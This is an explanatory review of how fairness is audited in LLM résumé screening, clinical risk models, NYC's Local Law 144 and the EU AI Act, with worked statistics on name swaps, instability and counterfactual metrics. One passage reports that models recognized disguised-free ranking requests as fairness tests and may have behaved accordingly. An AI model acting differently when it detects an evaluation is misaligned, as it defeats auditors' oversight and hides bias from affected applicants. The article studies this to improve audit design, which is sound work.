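
The researchers then had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table covers summaries written by Gemma and shows how often two names for the same applicant received scores on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. For example, if three of the eight names pass, one name passes and the other fails in 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 possible pairs.

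| What the scoring model read | Flips, scored by GPT-4o-mini | Flips, scored by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the scoring models read the résumé itself. These differences disappeared or became negligible when the models read only the fourth sentence, but individual scores became less stable. An audit of group averages would show an improvement because it doesn't measure the stability of individual scores.

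Nghiem and colleagues ran every summary prompt twice to measure how much the output varied when the name stayed the same. They called a change in the tone of the fourth sentence large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between reruns. Of the applications in which swapping names caused a large change, 72% to 88% also showed a large change on a rerun with the same name. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. Name swaps thus mostly affected applications that the model already handled inconsistently. The researchers suggest that an employer could run each résumé twice under the same name and send the unstable cases to a person, without knowing anyone's race.

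They also argue that the instability violates counterfactual fairness, because changing only the name changes the score. By the calculation above, this is true only of the part of the instability that exceeds ordinary variation between runs. In GPT-4o-mini's summaries, large changes were about as common between reruns as between names. In the three open models' summaries, large changes were more common between names, so the argument is stronger for those models.

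### Run-to-run variation in a shortlist

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this variation before testing any names. They compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each model scored 572 real résumés from 0 to 100 for jobs in 11 occupations, and the top five for each job formed a shortlist.

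The researchers scored the unchanged résumés seven times. Then they added a name to the top of one résumé at a time, keeping the other applicants' scores fixed.

| Model | Shortlist changes on a rerun | Shortlisted applicants who drop out with a white name | Shortlisted applicants who drop out with a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 43.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 10.2% | 6.5% |
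| JEV | 2.9% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Laya | 0% | 18.6% | 22.5% |

A third of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted applicants lose their place when given a Black name, but even more lose it when given a white name, and rerunning the model without changing the names changes 30% of the shortlist. An auditor who saw only the last column could therefore mistakenly attribute all of the losses in the first case to the Black name.

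The first column is only an approximate baseline for the other two, because a rerun can change every applicant's score, while the name test changes only one. That is probably why adding a name to the résumés GPT-6.1 Sol screens seems to change less than rerunning it on unchanged résumés. A closer baseline would rescore one unchanged résumé at a time.

Neither OpenAI model showed a statistically significant effect of names on scores or ranks. JEV scored résumés with Black names 0.24 points higher than those with white names on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference. JEV isn't necessarily the most biased of the three, because its scores vary only about an eighth as much between runs as GPT-6 Luna's, so the study could detect a tiny effect in JEV that it would miss in GPT-6 Luna.

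Rerunning a model does not always give a sufficient baseline. Laya gives identical scores on every run, but adding any name to the résumés removes about a fifth of the applicants from its shortlist. The useful baseline for such a model is another harmless edit, such as replacing one white name with another.

### What a name signals

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how names sound. Because a name can also suggest social class, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship.

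Later surveys are less reassuring. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies of how people perceive names. An auditor who tries to remove the class signal by choosing Black names common among well-educated families also weakens the race signal. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people are less likely to perceive such names, for example Jalen and Nia, as Black than names like DaShawn and Tanisha. Because people often perceive race and class together, Gaddis questions in *Signaling Class* whether the names in thousands of experiments measured what the researchers intended.

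Language models, like the people in those surveys, respond to more than race in a name. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence. Sex had the largest effect of the attributes they studied, followed by age, popularity and race. The task was far from résumé screening, but the result suggests a problem for audits. If an auditor's white names were most popular in the 1970s and the Black names in the 1990s, part of any racial gap could be a response to implied age.

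Using many names per group lets the auditor check whether a gap depends on a few of them. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names for each combination of race and sex, while Ul Haq and colleagues used two for most groups. More names don't help if all the names for one group share another connotation, such as class. An applicant called Tanisha has reason to object whether the model marks her down for race or for class, so confusing the two matters more for explaining a gap than for deciding whether to fix it.

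### Cues that remain after the swap

A real résumé can reveal a person's background through the clubs, volunteer work and interests it lists. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a paragraph of additional information, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or to none. All listed English as the only language.

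Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always succeeded with the most explicit cues, but with the faintest ones, success ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. If an auditor changes only the name on a résumé like these, the model may still respond to cues in the paragraph, and the audit will miss it. The swap can also create a mismatch between the name and the rest of the document, as with the hospital patient relabeled as white whose record still lists Spanish.

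A model that ignores names may still respond to other signs of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signaled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The average answers for Black and white users were nearly the same when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit statement. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. These were not hiring decisions, but the finding is a good reason to limit the conclusions of a name-swap audit to the effect of names.

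### How the answer format can create or hide an effect

Chen and Xiao also had models choose between two résumés. When they didn't allow ties and paired applicants with an Anglo comparator, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of comparisons as ties.

They conclude that the forced choice created the effect. Two other results support this better than the ties do, since a model could rate two people as equally qualified and still favor one group whenever it has to fill a single place. Under forced choice, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. And when a résumé with an added paragraph was compared with one without, the models chose the one with the paragraph 59% to 63% of the time for every ethnic background, and slightly more often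 if the paragraph was neutral. Adding text evidently mattered more than whose background it described.

Ties can also hide an effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank four applicants for a job, a loan or emergency care. The models declared a tie every time the applicants differed only in name, and every time they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models may therefore have had no preference, or they may have recognized the test and behaved accordingly.

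To get around this, the researchers disguised the test by mixing applicants of different quality, while balancing names and quality across the whole set. The models then never declared a tie, and their responses identified it as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. The study also collected ratings and yes-or-no decisions on single applicants, for 40,726 requests in all.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Résumés with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, a difference that would have been barely significant if it had been the only test. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect. Employers who use a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the order in which applicants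 are listed, whatever the results of a name-swapping audit.

To check that the method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study is good evidence against large effects of names but provides little evidence about very small ones. Its results are compatible with the gaps of a few points or less that Gao and colleagues found in recent models using far more pairs.

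An auditor can easily lose the main advantage of this design, as one of the study's own checks shows. In the subset used for that check, the Black and white names were on different applications. Rewording the instructions appeared to create a 0.32-point bias against Black applicants, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers accounted for the differences between applications. The same problem arises if a language model writes the different versions of a résumé. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may change how qualified the applicant seems while adding the demographic cue.

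### Sensitivity and performance

A model that approves everyone is useless as a screener, but it passes every test described so far because it shows no gap between names and its decision never changes when the name is swapped. Without correct answers to compare against, name-swap audits can measure how sensitive a model is to a name but not how well it performs for each group.

The two can come apart even if the model is useful. Suppose an auditor submits 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants under each name:

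| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 80 | 70 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 20 | 30 |

The model approves 100 of 200 applicants under either name, so the mean difference is zero. But its false negative and false positive rates are both 20% under white names and 30% under Black names. The model judges applicants less accurately under Black names, much as employers in the 2004 study gave applicants with Black names less credit for a better résumé. At least 20 decisions must flip when the names are swapped, but you couldn't tell from the flips alone which decisions were wrong.

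An auditor who has the correct answers, or "gold labels", can calculate these error rates under another group membership. In the hospital version, Pfohl and colleagues had to estimate each patient's outcome under another race. In résumé screening, the auditor keeps the qualifications fixed, so the correct answer is the same under both names.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built résumés with known correct answers. Starting from a real job description, they generated an applicant who met exactly the required qualifications. They made a worse applicant by removing one to three of these, and a better one by adding one to three of the preferred qualifications. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded a résumé and gave each copy a different demographic signal, either a name or something explicit such as an award from a professional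 association for a particular group. The models could choose an applicant or decline to choose. These are four of the nine models' results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Chose the better applicant | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B scores almost as well as GPT-5 in the last column, partly because it tends to decline to choose. It also declined in 26% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, identifies the better applicant when there is one but usually makes an arbitrary choice when there is none.

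The labels also let Castleman and colleagues examine equal and unequal pairs separately. When the applicants were equal and the signals explicit, the models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When one applicant was better qualified, the models' mistakes favored each race and sex at similar rates, so the researchers found no sign that the models were worse at recognizing merit in one group. An audit that used only equal applicants could not have tested this.

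These models date from 2025 or earlier. The test is also easier than real hiring because one applicant has everything the other has and more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. When the researchers based the test on real résumés, the models chose the better applicant 9 percentage points less often on average. Judging models by correct answers alone has another weakness. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that even the models best at identifying strong candidates reversed many decisions when someone reworded a résumé without changing the applicant's competence.

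Ul Haq and colleagues tested the models on 1,759 pairs of résumés and job descriptions already labeled for whether the résumé fits the job. The two OpenAI models and JEV had modest AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.65. Laya, whose answers never contradict each other, scored 0.52, little better than guessing. At its chosen threshold, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of suitable applicants. The study doesn't show whether the model missed more in one group, because the researchers removed the names from these résumés and tested names only on the other dataset, which has no labels.

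For their audit, Yashwant and colleagues created 100 applicants, some deliberately unsuitable, and tested each with nine demographic variations. This lets them look for unsuitable applicants whom a demographic cue helps as well as suitable applicants whom it hurts. However, someone still has to decide who counts as suitable. If an employer uses recruiters' past decisions as labels, a model will score better on the audit for repeating the recruiters' biases. Job performance would be a better standard, but the employer can observe it only for the people it hired.

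## Toolkits, guidelines and audit rules: what ordinary evaluations compute

An employer that screens job applicants with software in New York City may have to publish a bias audit, but the auditor doesn't have to swap names on applications or find out who was qualified. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had an audit within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits of commercial products.

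Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, describe what an audit must contain. For each race, each sex and each combination of the two, the auditor reports the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

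The law therefore calls only for observed rates, with no adjustment for covariates and no counterfactual test. The invented screener in the last section, which approved half of the applicants under either name, would have a perfect ratio of 1 even though it judged applicants less accurately under Black names. The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. If fewer women than men in the applicant pool hold a required license, a tool that treats licensed women and men alike will still select fewer women. (As in *Griggs*, the requirement itself may be the problem, and then a low ratio is a useful warning.)

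When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and all of them are men.

Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that is not historical. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the test data were scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the tool. The definition might also allow résumés with swapped names, but the required figures would still be selection rates.

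### How many employers comply

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. The researchers suggested that lawyers may see ignoring the law as less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. These low numbers don't show how many employers break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their software.

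The New York State Comptroller has since criticized the city's enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the audits among the problems, and report that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. Law firms expect stricter enforcement. In January, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advised employers to prepare for it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the responsible agency has gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and recommends that companies inventory their automated employment decision tools. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but they would still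 contain only selection rates and impact ratios.

### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants without this information than with it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x other applicants have no recorded group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

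s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 are women, the women's selection rate is between 27% (40 of 150) and 60% (90 of 150), depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and their impact ratio is between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. They accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

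Organizations often lack demographic data for legal reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's data protection law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and that US lenders must treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex. Some job applicants also withhold their sex because they fear discrimination.

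An evaluator can guess each person's group from other information, such as an address. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that guessing can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 20% in one group and 40% in another of equal size, and the guesses are right for 80% of people in each. If wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, the estimated rates are 24% and 36%, so the 20-point gap appears to be 12 points.

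Guessing people's group can make a gap look larger than it is if the model relies on the same information as the guess. Suppose a model wrongly flags everyone in one neighborhood and nobody elsewhere, and that 80% of one group and 20% of the other live there. The true gap in the rate of wrongful flags is 60 percentage points. An evaluator who assumes that everyone in the neighborhood belongs to the first group and everyone else to the second will find a gap of 100 points.

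Counterfactual metrics usually need the missing group labels too. An evaluator must know each person's group to compare cFPRs between groups, and can't switch a person's race in the data if it was never recorded. Name-swap audits are an exception, because the auditor chooses the group when choosing the name.

Google's *Fairness*, a unit in an online course for developers, recommends "counterfactual fairness" for data in which most group labels are missing. In its example, only 6 of 100 college applicants have a recorded group. Among those six, the evaluator looks for two people from different groups who are otherwise identical and checks whether the model makes the same prediction for both.

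This is a third meaning of the phrase, since it involves neither another treatment nor a change to anyone's race. It is also a very weak test. A deterministic model that doesn't receive group membership will always pass, however unfair its other inputs are, because it gives identical applicants the same output. With dozens of covariates, the evaluator may not find any identical pairs to compare. The course does warn that checking a handful of pairs can miss problems that affect whole groups.

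### What the toolkits compute

Developers who want more than selection rates can use free packages, the best known of which are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. Yashwant and colleagues describe them as tools for comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes in a single population. The packages do not natively support tests that compare several versions of the same person.

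An auditor loses information by analyzing name-swap results as if the two versions of each résumé came from different people. In the last section's example of 10,000 résumés, 500 got a yes only with the white name and 400 only with the Black name. A test that compares the two versions of each résumé uses only those 900 cases. The difference of 100 is 3.3 times its standard error (√900 = 30), which is strong evidence of an effect. If the auditor treats the versions as 20,000 separate applicants, the same difference, 1 percentage point, is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the auditor would probably attribute it to chance.

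Yashwant and colleagues built their own set of nine metrics for this reason. They work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, but they call their results a worked example, not a description of any deployed system. They recommend repeated trials before anyone relies on such results for legal purposes.

One of the nine metrics borrows the four-fifths rule but is based on the share of the original shortlist that remains after a demographic cue is added. If adding the same cue to every résumé causes two of the ten shortlisted applicants to be replaced, the selection rate stays the same, but this ratio falls from 1 to 0.8. A low value may therefore reflect an unstable ranking rather than discrimination.

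The larger obstacle for counterfactual metrics is the information they require. The table shows what each kind of metric needs and who would probably have to supply it.

| Metric | What the evaluator needs | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Predictions and groups | An analyst with access to the records |
| Observed error rate | The same, plus outcomes | The same analyst, once outcomes are known |
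| Error rate after case-mix adjustment | The same, plus covariates and a model of group membership | A statistician, and someone to decide which differences to adjust for |
| Counterfactual error rate | Predictions, groups, outcomes, treatment records, the covariates behind treatment decisions, and a propensity or outcome model | A statistician, and the staff who make those decisions |
| Path-specific error rate | Groups, outcomes, a model that can be rerun, and a causal graph | The model's developer, a statistician and experts on the subject |
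| Attribute counterfactual, with covariates recomputed | Groups, covariates, a model that can be rerun, a causal graph and equations fitted to it | The same people |
| Name-swap audit | A model that can be rerun, documents and tested names | The model's developer and an auditor |

A hospital that buys a risk score can estimate counterfactual error rates from the predictions in its own records. Methods that change a person's attribute require new predictions, so the hospital may need the vendor's help. Case-mix adjustment is the easiest step beyond observed error rates because hospitals already record many of the covariates, but choosing which ones to adjust for raises the questions about disadvantage discussed earlier.

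### A package for causal metrics

Fairlogue, the toolkit used for the glaucoma model, can estimate counterfactual error rates if the user specifies a treatment. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents an Amazon package for metrics based on changing the protected attribute. Mahajan writes that causal metrics are rarely used in practice because they are harder to compute, they often can't be identified from the data, and people disagree about the causal graph.

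Computing time seems to be the smallest of these problems. On 50,000 records, the package's group metrics take under about half a second. Its test of individual counterfactual fairness takes about a second per person even when run in parallel, so testing everyone would take about 14 hours, which is slow but manageable for an annual audit.

The package doesn't determine which graph is right. For the group metrics, the user must say which covariates the protected attribute influences (mediators) and which are associated with it for other reasons (confounders). The individual test requires a complete graph.

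The package also adds to the confusion over names by using "counterfactual equalized odds" for Zhang and Bareinboim's path-specific error rates, whereas Coston and colleagues use the term for equal cFPR and cFNR. A hospital that wanted to know how a model would perform if nobody received treatment could easily choose this function, which measures something else.

Like the original method, the function can't handle mediators, so Mahajan removes them and retrains the model. For the Adult census data, this meant dropping education and occupation, and the retrained model predicted a low income for everyone. It had no error gap left to split, and the audit gave no information about the model that someone might actually use.

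One of the published results also looks wrong. In data on law students, the package estimated a gap of 0.978 in predicted grades between white and Black students, of which 0.55 was a direct effect of race. It also estimated that changing individual students' race altered their predictions by only 0.001. Mahajan says this illustrates that a model can be fair to individuals but not to groups. But the analysis assumes no confounders, in which case the average effect of changing a student's race should equal the whole gap. At least one of the figures must be wrong, or the two calculations used different causal models. Users should check that the package's results agree with each other before reporting them.

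### What medical researchers report

In medicine, even the simplest fairness metrics are uncommon. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree and Lin, 2025) examined 45 high-impact papers, collected in late 2023, on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Some had separate models for women and men, but none had them for different racial or ethnic groups.

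The most thorough guide to the available metrics is *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review that Matos, Van Calster and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026. They screened 820 records and extracted 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers, but excluded causal notions of fairness that require counterfactual predictions. The review therefore can't show how often researchers use such notions, and it offers developers no advice on attribute counterfactuals.

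Only 19 of the 63 metrics were designed for health care. Forty-eight of the 63 compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and the other 15 use predictions alone. Matos and colleagues advise evaluators to choose between these two kinds by asking whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable standard. If the outcomes reflect unequal access to care, for example, the evaluator should use metrics that ignore them.

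This advice leaves out cases like the hospital's home visits, where the recorded outcomes are accurate but treatment has changed them. Estimating Y⁰ is a third option in such cases.

The same problem affects one of the few metrics that the review recommends. Subgroup net benefit measures how useful a model's flags are in each group. It is the only one of the 63 that Matos and colleagues class as a measure of clinical usefulness, and they recommend it when there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold. It can be written as

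net benefit = (correct flags − w × false alarms) / number of patients

where w is the odds at the flagging threshold. For a threshold of 50%, w is 1. In the hospital example from the first section, Group A has 30 correct flags and 12 false alarms among 100 patients, so its net benefit is 0.18. Group B has 15 correct flags and 27 apparent false alarms, so its net benefit is −0.12, which suggests that the hospital would do better to flag nobody in that group. Without the visits, Group B's net benefit would also have been 0.18. The model looks harmful only because the visits it led to were successful.

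Another recommended metric, conditional statistical parity, comes closer to case-mix adjustment. It compares flagging rates among patients who share a legitimate characteristic, such as having the same other illnesses. Matos and colleagues advise against equalized odds as a single measure because it combines two kinds of error and is hard to interpret. They prefer separate rates, as in most of the tables here.

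They also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics and have largely neglected how much data an evaluation needs. Rountree and Lin make a similar observation about intervals. Intervals and sample size matter even more for counterfactual metrics, because weighting makes estimates for small groups less certain.

Reporting guidelines do little to change these habits. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline updated in 2024, sets out the minimum that researchers should report in papers on clinical prediction models. Matos and colleagues say that it and two similar guidelines address fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". Researchers therefore have to choose for themselves between observed rates, adjusted comparisons and counterfactual tests, and observed rates need the least data.

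### The EU AI Act and a causal graph fixed in advance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also leaves the choice of metric open. It classes systems that evaluate job candidates, among others, as high-risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, technical documentation and human oversight, but these requirements do not specify whether to use observed rates, adjusted comparisons or counterfactual tests.

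Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose using causal metrics as evidence under the Act, based on their own interpretation of how the two connect. Before using a model, an institution would publish a causal graph and mark each path from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden. This would prevent a lender from waiting until a gap appears and then attributing it to education or family status. The audit measures the share of decisions that change when the attribute changes only along the forbidden paths.

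The test used 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, based partly on published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority. Two experts independently proposed which variables influence loan decisions and which of those influences are acceptable. Their agreement was 0.81 on the first question and 0.74 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement would probably be lower between a lender and the people it turns down.

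| Graph used to audit a model that penalizes women directly | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Correct graph | 43.0% |
| Graph without the arrow from sex to the decision | 1.2% |
| Correct graph with one false arrow added | 44.5% |

Leaving out one arrow from the graph brings the result well below the proposed limit of 5%, so a lender could pass by denying the influence the audit is meant to detect. Publishing the graph would at least let outsiders object. An auditor able to run the model could also catch this by flipping the applicants' recorded sex.

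In another test, which is harder to accept, they penalized applicants over 55 and treated age as a stand-in for sex. The audit found that 39% of decisions changed. But in their published equations, age does not depend on sex, so changing an applicant's sex could not have affected the decision through age. Either the code differs from the equations, or the audit attributed an effect of age alone to sex.
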